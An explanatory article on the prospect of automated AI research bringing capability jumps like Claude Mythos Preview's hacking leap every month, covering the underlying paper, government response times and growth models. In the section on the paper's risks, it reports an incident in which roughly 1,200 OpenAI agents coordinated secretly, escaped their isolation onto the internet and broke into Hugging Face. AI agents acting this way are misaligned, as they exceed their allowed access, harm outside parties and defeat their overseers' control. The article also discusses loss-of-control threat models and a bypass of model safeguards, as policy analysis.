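# Alan Chan on “Mythos-level moments” every month: how automated AI research could outpace policymakers

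## What Alan Chan said and the paper he was explaining

In October 2026 Alan Chan, a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), told reporters what an "intelligence explosion" might look like to a government. The term means a period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so fast that years of progress fit into months or less. Chan used the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that the American company Anthropic had announced that April and that had far greater hacking ability than its predecessors. Anthropic's Logan Graham called it a step change, in a post that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. In an intelligence explosion, Chan said, jumps like that would arrive in new domains every month instead of every year.

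A "Mythos-level moment" is a jump of this kind in any one domain, about as large and consequential as the one in April. Chan was describing a scenario, roughly what a government would face if an explosion happened. He gave no date for it.

GovAI, where Chan works, is a research organisation that studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. Earlier in 2026 he was first author of a paper on how to measure the automation of AI research. In October he was explaining *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), which the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy at the University of Cambridge published on 28 September 2026. Chan is the first of its 22 authors. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity, so they were not speaking for their employers.

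The paper drew attention partly because of those employers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the work modern AI is based on, are both authors. So are Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft. Most of the others are academics or policy researchers, including the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek, who has posts at the University of Virginia and Anthropic.

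The names on the list deserve some weight and are a good reason to read the argument, but they are a poor substitute for checking it. Pachocki and Clark can see inside companies whose records outsiders mostly cannot check. But nobody on the list has seen an intelligence explosion, and people who work at AI companies have a commercial interest in the belief that AI will soon be enormously powerful. Hinton had been warning about AI for years, as Olson (2026) notes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, so we can learn little about the newest evidence from his signature. On the other hand, the authors ask governments to supervise the companies that employ some of them, which is an odd way to seek publicity.

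### Automation, self-improvement, explosion

Reports on this subject often use three terms as if they were interchangeable, and the argument is hard to follow unless they stay apart.

AI R&D automation means that AI systems do the research and development work of building better AI, with little human direction. This work includes writing code, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The degree of automation depends heavily on what one counts. Chan and colleagues cite two figures from Anthropic. By May 2026, AI systems wrote over 80% of the code that the company approved, up from low single digits in January 2025. In August 2026, they completed only 26% of its R&D work with no more than high-level human supervision. Both figures can be true because AI systems can write nearly all the code while people still decide what to try and whether it worked. The second figure had risen faster,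 from 1% in March.

Automation makes recursive self-improvement possible, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes several such loops. In the classic software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, the data and the later stages of training, and the resulting better system does the same. AI could also design better chips, creating a hardware loop. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because it is quicker. A company can use an improved system in its own research almost at once, whereas it usually takes years before factories can make better chips.

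A loop like this does not necessarily speed up without limit. Suppose a company takes twelve months to build a better AI system, and the new system makes its research twice as fast. If the next improvement is as hard as the last, it takes six months. If it is twice as hard, it takes twelve months, and if it is three times as hard, it takes eighteen. The loop exists in all three cases, but progress accelerates only in the first. Computer chips have long had a similar loop, because better chips run better tools for designing chips. The authors suggest that AI may be different in how much of the work on the next generation the current one would do. As AI systems take over more of the tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger part of the research.

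An intelligence explosion is the case in which the loop accelerates enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. Chan and colleagues trace the idea to Alan Turing in 1951 and the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. They acknowledge in a note that it is tricky to define exactly what would count as an explosion, and they leave that to future work. A government trying to decide whether one has started would need a more precise definition than "years into months". Chan's comparison gives officials at least a rough scale, in units they have some experience of.

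### What the paper claims

Chan and colleagues argue that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion through software alone. As AI systems get better and faster at research, a company effectively gains more researchers. According to GovAI's summary for policymakers, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more because AI systems can run many copies in parallel. These added researchers build better systems, which increase research capacity again. Several things could slow this loop: ideas get harder to find, experiments need data and computing power, some tasks may resist automation, and some steps are slow however many researchers there are. Training a new model, for example, can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues think the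 loop could overcome these obstacles, though they call their evidence preliminary and in places mixed or indirect. In one of their calculations, research speeds up until a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. They want governments to gain more insight into what AI companies are doing, develop ways to restrain a speed-up, and prepare for its effects.

They expect great benefits, such as medical cures that arrive years or decades early, and they sort the dangers into three groups. The first is that capabilities outrun society's ability to steer and adapt. The dangers of advanced AI, from biological and cyber attacks to the disruption of work, would all come sooner, and some defences would not speed up to match. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to make the vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. The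 second is loss of oversight and control. People who do less of the research have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong, and may lose the skill to notice it. The paper cites a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work on hacking tests in isolation from one another, coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the extreme case, according to the paper, a loss of control could end in human extinction. The third group concerns power. Courts, legislatures, rival companies and rival states can check one another only so long as none of them can vastly out-think the rest. An explosion might turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and even the prospect of that could tempt a rival state to strike first.

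The authors repeatedly present all of this as conditional, writing that an explosion "could" follow from automation. Some of the coverage was looser. Olson reported at one point that self-improving models "will" create one, though later in the same article Olson describes the authors as thinking it far from certain. The authors also say that the productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough to start an explosion, but they judge that the newest systems are probably getting close. They allow that an explosion in AI research might have milder effects than they fear. AI systems could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before they do so in general, which would give society more time. Even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much if laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulation remain as slow as they are now.

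Nobody knows when AI research will be fully automated, and the authors say only that full automation within the next few years deserves to be taken seriously. Their tentative date of mid-2028 is for a stage of automation in which AI systems might complete research projects that would take a person months, if a recent trend in the length of tasks they can manage continues. They also calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

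In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on the subject and found that experts disagreed about what the growing use of AI in AI research meant. Some took it as a sign that full automation was coming, perhaps with a rapid acceleration in research. Others saw a mundane extension of the software tools that programmers have always used. The jump from 1% to 26% at Anthropic, a year after the workshop, makes the mundane view of automation harder to hold. It does much less to settle the dispute about acceleration, because the remaining three quarters of the work can still limit the pace of research.

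### Three claims in one remark

Chan's comparison is easy to picture, but it combines three claims that depend on different evidence, so someone could accept any one and reject the other two.

**AI research speeds up about twelvefold.** Going from one jump a year to one a month requires a speed-up factor of about 12, meaning that about 12 months of AI progress at the 2026 pace fit into one calendar month. The paper's figure is 10, or a jump about every five weeks, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. Chan's remark suggests a steady pace, whereas in the model he and his colleagues use, the pace keeps rising for as long as research yields enough progress. Monthly jumps would then be a stage on the way to something faster, unless one of the obstacles stopped the acceleration first. The twelvefold figure also assumes that the 2026 pace is one Mythos-level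 moment a year, and a single event in April is weak evidence for a rate.

**The gains appear as large jumps in new domains.** Faster research does not guarantee this. Twelve times as much progress could mostly mean cheaper systems that do the same things, or further gains in fields where AI is already strong. The paper's calculation cannot distinguish these outcomes from jumps in new domains, because it tracks only "software quality", which is supposed to cover both doing old tasks more efficiently and doing new ones. The paper says it is unclear how to weigh the two against each other. It also predicts that domains will differ. In mathematics and programming, an AI system can make an attempt, check it at once and learn from the result, while in biology it may have to wait for an experiment. A monthly jump in some domain is therefore more plausible than a monthly jump in a new one. New domains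 would give governments the most trouble, because each would involve a different set of agencies, laws and defences.

**Governments cannot keep up.** The evidence for this claim is about institutions as much as AI. It depends on how long it takes to put the main protective measures in place after a jump in capability. Chan and colleagues believe that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so they conclude that governments have to prepare beforehand. "Once an intelligence explosion begins," they write, "the window for action may close." But response times vary. In computer security, defenders can use the same AI as attackers, so both might speed up together, at least where human organisations do not slow them down.

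Chan's whole scenario is therefore less likely than any of its parts. Suppose, for example, that the speed-up has a 50% chance of happening, the jumps have a 50% chance if the speed-up happens, and governments have a 50% chance of failing if both happen. The whole scenario then has a one-in-eight chance. But that is no reason to relax, because governments could be too slow even if the other two parts don't happen. A government that takes two years to pass a law and set up an agency is already too slow for one Mythos-level moment a year.

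## The release of Claude Mythos as a unit of measurement

Nearly everything that followed the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview has a date, and those dates partly show how quickly institutions react to a jump in AI capability. The size of the jump is harder to measure. Chan's comparison depends on both, because a Mythos every month means little without an estimate of how big Mythos was and how much work it caused.

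### What Anthropic announced

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. The company had found that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead gave it to organisations that would use it for defence, under a programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, had access from the start, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of free use. It expected other developers, some of them perhaps less careful, to have similar models before long, and it wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as they could first.

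Much of the later argument about Mythos came from confusing two skills: finding a flaw, which means noticing a mistake in a program, and exploiting it, which means turning that mistake into something an intruder can use. An attacker needs both, and earlier models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic with flaws in the Firefox web browser. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. This skill was one of the main reasons for restricting the model, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

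Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the change to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. If they are right, a developer may not know which domain the next jump will appear in until it tests the finished model.

### How much better it was

Anthropic sells the model, so its figures are a poor measure of what the model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, ran its own tests.

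One of AISI's tests was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next-best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, that improvement could be luck, but the newer version also solved another simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

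Nobody was defending these networks, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside them. AISI could not say how the model would do against good defences.

AISI also used a set of shorter hacking exercises to measure the pace of progress. It timed human experts on over a third of these and relied on expert estimates for the rest. A model's score is the length, in human working time, of the exercises it completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. It is difficult to say by how much, because the exercises had become too easy. Only six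 would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under a tight limit on how much text it could process. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the size of the jump. It combines about fifteen hacking tests, most of which test exploitation, into a single index and fits a straight line to the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, on which a model this good at exploiting flaws would have appeared around November 2026. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5.

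Epoch AI could not tell how large the gain in finding flaws was. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and by 262% in May. But Project Glasswing had just given defenders a great deal of free computing and a reason to look, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same amount of computing. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's real advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

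Mythos seems to have been a much bigger jump in hacking than in AI as a whole. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and in March it tested an early version of Mythos Preview. It estimated that the model could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time. thezvi considered this on trend and the results at 80% reliability modestly above trend. The early version was weaker than the one Anthropic released to its partners, so METR's result probably understates the change somewhat.

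### Was it publicity?

Many security experts suspected that Anthropic was advertising. Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its figures. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, printed an early reaction that the story "smells overhyped", for much the same reason.

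The best-known technical argument is from Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells a competing system. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the flaws Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap models that anyone can download, and they recovered much of the same analysis. But *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the models received the relevant parts of the code, a description of the flaw to look for, and hints. Finding the relevant code in a program with millions of lines is a large part of the job.

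The sceptics have a good case about finding flaws but a much weaker one about exploiting them. Anthropic's most quotable claim was that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. With a big enough budget, older models might have found a good part of them. But AISI, which had no product to sell, saw a model finish simulated attacks that none had finished before. Some people who thought GPT-5.5 was just as good had compared it with the early version of Mythos Preview, or had used tests on which both models already scored close to the maximum.

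Anthropic benefited from the attention, and when it later sold a model of this class to the public, it charged twice the price of its Opus models. That is a reason to discount what the company says about itself, but not the exploitation scores that other organisations measured.

### Nine weeks of responses

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large banks (five, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*). Many of the executives were already in Washington for another meeting, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Canadian officials discussed the model with bank executives three days later. By 16 April, British ministers had written an open letter to businesses and the European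 Central Bank was preparing to question banks, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026).

In Washington that week, finance officials had expected to spend the meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank on the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but many of them wanted to talk about Mythos instead, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported on 20 April that Australia's market regulator was also monitoring the matter. Two days later, a British industry group that the Bank of England convenes met and declared the sector "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

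The alarm spread within days, but most of the early response was talk. On 15 May, more than five weeks after the release, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement, as CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) recounts. They warned that AI models could already do more than a skilled human hacker, faster and at lower cost, and told firms to fix flaws more quickly. The statement gathered their existing advice, and a note at the end of the FCA version says it is not meant to introduce new expectations.

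Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Repairs lagged far behind, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers of such software, and they had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

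Schneier found the low number suspicious. Anthropic's explanation is that many reports were recent, some fixes go unannounced, and maintainers were overloaded. This is plausible, because companies that scanned their own code with a weaker public model, and so didn't have to wait for a volunteer to read a report, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Governments were slowest to settle rules and access. In May the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, while the Commerce Department and national security officials fought over who should be in charge of testing. President Trump dropped one version of an executive order after companies complained of overregulation, and signed a milder one on 2 June. It provides for a month of early access to advanced models, down from 90 days in the earlier draft (Defense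 One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary. Federal agencies had until 1 August to design it (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The European Commission did not confirm an agreement on access to Mythos until 1 June (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

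On the day of Trump's order, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview that Anthropic kept for vetted users, but a weaker model answers risky requests about hacking or biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's Dianne Penn explained the timing by saying the company felt "more confident" in its safeguards, quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month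 before. Even so, a week is a short time to go from lacking such safeguards to relying on them, and outsiders could not easily check which statement was closer to the truth.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days after announcement |
|---|---|---|
| US officials brief heads of large banks | 7 April | 0 |
| Canadian officials meet bank executives | 10 April | 3 |
| British ministers have written to businesses | by 16 April | 9 or fewer |
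| British industry group declares the sector prepared | 22 April | 15 |
| British authorities issue a joint statement | 15 May | 38 |
| Maintainers have fixed 75 of 530 reported open-source flaws | 22 May | 45 |
| European Commission confirms an agreement on access | 1 June | 55 |
| US executive order; Glasswing grows by about 150 organisations | 2 June | 56 |
| General release of Fable 5 with safeguards | 9 June | 63 |
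| Deadline for the voluntary US testing framework | 1 August | 116 |

The main protective measures for Mythos took longer to put in place than the 63 days between its announcement and the release of Fable 5 on 9 June. Many reported flaws were still open in late May, and the American framework did not exist yet. The count also starts too late, because partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on the new models because researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and restored it on 1 July, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts. Three months is therefore a fair minimum for the response time, and with monthly jumps such responses would overlap.

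The circumstances were also unusually favourable. Anthropic noticed the danger, announced it and kept the model away from attackers while defenders worked. It expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. If one of them had built such a model first and released it, defenders would have had no head start.

### A test for the next one

Without a rule for what counts as a Mythos-level moment, any impressive product launch could qualify. The events of April to June suggest a rule with three conditions.

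The jump has to be large relative to the trend. Half a year ahead is a reasonable cut-off, though any exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. Mythos Preview qualifies because it was about seven months ahead, while GPT-5.5 was only about three. Mythos 5 doesn't count as a second moment because it was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's intervals are wide, so a borderline case would need more than one index to settle it. The trend should also stay fixed at the pace of 2026. If analysts kept updating it during an intelligence explosion, enormous monthly gains would soon look normal and nothing would count as a jump.

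The domain must be one where people who never use the model could get hurt. A chess program that made ten years of progress at once would easily meet the condition on size, but finance ministers would not need to know about it. Hacking qualifies because banks, hospitals and power grids run on software.

The jump also has to require action outside the company that made the model. The objection about publicity matters here, because a good press campaign could also lead bank executives to meet. Their meetings show that they were alarmed, but the flaws are better evidence that action was needed. By 22 May, outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that the model rated as serious and had confirmed 1,094 of them as serious. Somebody had to repair those, whether or not an older model could have found them, and Anthropic could not do it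 by changing its own product.

One could object that the condition on size is a mistake. Zvi, the blogger who discussed METR's results, argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos fit the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time since earlier models. He thinks it mattered because it crossed a threshold beyond which hacking ability becomes dangerous. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, also describes a threshold effect. They have a point, since gradual progress across a dangerous threshold could require as much action as a sudden jump. A government should watch for both, but it has a better chance of seeing gradual progress coming, and Chan's remark was about jumps.

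The seven-month figure gives a second way to calculate the speed-up in Chan's scenario. To gain seven months on the 2026 trend in a single month, AI would have to make eight months of progress in that month, one to keep up with the trend and seven to get ahead of it, which is a speed-up factor of 8. Epoch AI's interval of 3 to 13 months gives factors from 4 to 14, a range that includes the factor of 12 implied by Chan's remark. At a factor of 12, any domain that shared fully in the speed-up would gain eleven months on the 2026 trend every month, more than hacking gained with Mythos.

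## The case that automated research could bring such jumps every month

To fit twelve months of AI progress into one, a company would need far more research than its staff can do. People who take an intelligence explosion seriously think that copies of an expert-level AI system could do this research, first by outnumbering the human staff and then by improving the software they run on. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that this could happen without a sudden breakthrough, through the ordinary software improvements that companies already make, as long as AI finds them.

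### How many researchers a company could run

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this workforce by counting tokens, the chunks of text that AI models read and write. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million.

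Chan and colleagues took the method from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, which estimated about 7 million workers for OpenAI's GPT-5. That figure covers only tasks that AI can already do, so to apply the method to all of AI research, they have to assume that an expert-level AI researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

That assumption could easily fail at first. Forethought considers an AI system that has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies of it would do the work of a few thousand experts, about as many as the leading companies already have. A workforce of 20 million would also use all 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI can generate, leaving none for paying ChatGPT customers. If the company gave a tenth of its capacity to research, it would have 2 million researchers.

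Two million is still hundreds of times the human staff, and the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the drop. If those rates applied to an automated workforce, it would grow a hundredfold in between eight months and two years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. So an expensive first generation of AI researchers would probably delay the expansion rather than prevent it.

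It is less clear what all these researchers would achieve. Chan and colleagues argue that if today's human researchers were ten times fewer or slower, AI progress would probably slow dramatically. This is a good reason to think that research labour matters, but adding researchers is not symmetrical with removing them. A company that lost nine tenths of its researchers would keep its most valuable projects going, whereas one with ten times as many would have to find useful work for the extra ones.

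### The loop in equations

Forethought explains the loop with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers write them in a month and a half, and the doubling after that takes just over a month. The intervals shrink so quickly that all the later doublings, however many there are, fit into the first eight months. If each doubling instead takes more than twice as many papers as the last, progress slows down.

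The standard model replaces papers with a formula that economists use for innovation in general. Let A be the level of AI software and E the amount of research labour. The speed at which A rises is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly get in each other's way. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

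Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, labour depends on software. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers, so E is proportional to A. Put that into the formula, divide by A, and the growth rate of software, g, is

g = c · A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate. Researchers usually state this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, known as the returns to research. Roughly speaking, r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, holds steady if r is exactly 1, and fades if r is below 1.

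The same formula gives the timing. A grows at the rate g, so g itself grows at the rate (λ−β)·g. It follows that 1/g falls in a straight line from its starting value 1/g₀:

1/g = 1/g₀ − (λ−β)·t

Progress is ten times faster when 1/g has lost nine tenths of its starting value, which happens after

T = 0.9 / ((λ−β)·g₀)

If (λ−β)·g₀ is 0.6 a year, T is 1.5 years.

Chan and colleagues use values close to this: λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39, and a first doubling of software efficiency that takes 4.5 months. This implies a starting growth rate of about 1.6 a year, or roughly a fivefold annual improvement. Multiplying that rate by 0.39 gives 0.63, so T is 17 months. Adding up the doublings, as the paper does, gives the same answer. Each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, and after nine the pace is more than ten times today's.

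With the same inputs, the formula also gives a date for the twelvefold pace in Chan's remark:

| Speed-up factor | Months after full automation | One yearly jump arrives every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 months |
| 2 | 9.5 | 6 months |
| 5 | 15.2 | 10.4 weeks |
| 10 | 17.1 | 5.2 weeks |
| 12 | 17.4 | month |

The pace takes more than half of the 17 months to double. A government that waited for a clear doubling would then have less than eight months before the jumps became monthly. It would see three or four Mythos-level moments over the full 17 months, because the model projects about 3.6 years of progress at today's pace in that time.

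The last rows also show why nobody should take the equation literally to the end. The pace goes from tenfold to twelvefold in ten days, and about seven weeks later it becomes infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would really happen. People who use such models think the curve might fit for a while, perhaps across an enormous range of capability, before progress hits some limit. For Chan's remark to hold, the curve only has to fit until the pace reaches twelvefold.

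The model covers only software, but AI progress today also comes from more computing power. If each contributes half and computing power keeps growing as it does now, software would have to improve 23 times as fast as today for overall progress to be twelve times as fast. In the model, software reaches that speed only about three weeks after it reaches twelve times today's.

### Whether r is above 1

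The argument so far depends on r, and the evidence for its value is rather thin. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that under steady growth r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They list estimates that software efficiency improves threefold a year in the main phase of training and tenfold across all AI software, and that staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year. With the threefold software estimate, r is about 1.6 if staff double each year and 1 if they triple. With the tenfold estimate, r is between 2.1 and 3.3. These values count only staff as research effort, and would be lower if the computing power for experiments were included.

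Chan and colleagues rely on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which measures research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. Its central estimates of r for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. At that level of confidence, the estimates rule out a fizzle in only one of the three fields.

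Forethought had earlier collected a wider set of estimates, mostly from Epoch AI. It most trusted the estimate for computer vision, which was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The others were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought then adjusted for what these figures leave out. Improvements made after the main training phase might double r, and so might new capabilities, as opposed to more efficient versions of old ones. Its best guess after these adjustments was 1 to 4. But all the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth. Forethought therefore lowered its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware is held fixed.

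The adjustments are larger than the gap between the original estimates and 1, so the result depends heavily on judgement. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and list errors in both directions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds errors in both directions: some earlier analyses used estimates of software progress that were too low, but they also ignored innovations that help mainly in very large training runs. Nobody knows how large any of these errors are, so they may not cancel out.

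Even if r is above 1, the timing depends heavily on how far above. With β at 1.01 and the starting pace Chan and colleagues use, progress becomes ten times faster within about seven months if r is 1.9. This takes two years and nine months if r is 1.2, five and a half years if it is 1.1, and eleven years if it is 1.05. The paper's figure of about a year and a half is for the average of the three fields, where r is 1.39, and the range of 1.2 to 1.9 gives a much wider span of dates. The starting pace matters less. If software initially improves threefold a year instead of fivefold, the average case takes about two years, and if it improves tenfold, one year.

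The value of λ is also a problem. The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed depends on the difference λ−β, which can vary widely for the same r. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. This is odd, since researchers often duplicate each other's work, and Ord describes the standard model as having a λ of at most 1. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes two years, which is a modest delay. With a λ of 0.5, it would take four years.

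### Adding chips and the wider economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, first circulated January 2026) models a network of sectors where progress in one helps research in the others. Better chips help software researchers, for example, and better software helps chip designers. The model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, when the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

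Two sectors can accelerate together even if neither could alone. Suppose that making software 1% better speeds up progress in software by 0.8% and in chips by 0.3%, and that making chips 1% better speeds up progress in chips by 0.8% and in software by 0.3%. In either sector alone, growth would slow down, because each 1% improvement has to speed up progress by more than 1% for the growth rate to rise. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, so growth accelerates in both. Davidson and his co-authors work out the general condition for any number of sectors.

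In a simple simulation, AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches infinity within six years. This result holds even if there are tasks AI cannot do, provided that automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough. How fast it will spread is an open question, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

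Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that a feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The two chip loops make some kind of acceleration more likely than the software estimates alone suggest, but they are slower than the software loop, so they lend less support to the monthly jumps Chan describes. Someone could therefore be quite confident that AI will eventually speed up its own progress and still think a monthly pace soon after full automation is no more than 50% likely.

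The modelling papers are also less independent than they look. Davidson is an author of both, and he, Eth and Korinek are among the September paper's 22 authors. Many of the estimates of r come from Epoch AI, so if its way of measuring research effort is wrong, several analyses are wrong too.

### The assumptions that carry the result

The biggest assumption is full automation. In the equations, research labour grows in step with software because AI does all the work. If people still had to do a tenth of it, they would become the bottleneck and that link would break down. Cunningham and colleagues work out a condition that also covers partial automation. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think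 it has been increasing.

r also has to stay above 1 for long enough. To reach a tenfold pace with the inputs that Chan and colleagues use, software has to become about 370 times as efficient on the same hardware. There must be some physical limit to such improvements. Forethought argues that it probably isn't close to the first systems that can automate AI research. Humans are presumably not the most intelligent beings possible, only the first on Earth that were intelligent enough to do science. Those first systems will also have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, so there should be plenty of waste to remove. This seems right as far as it goes, but it supports a high ceiling and says little about how hard the climb is. r could fall below 1 long before software got near the limit.

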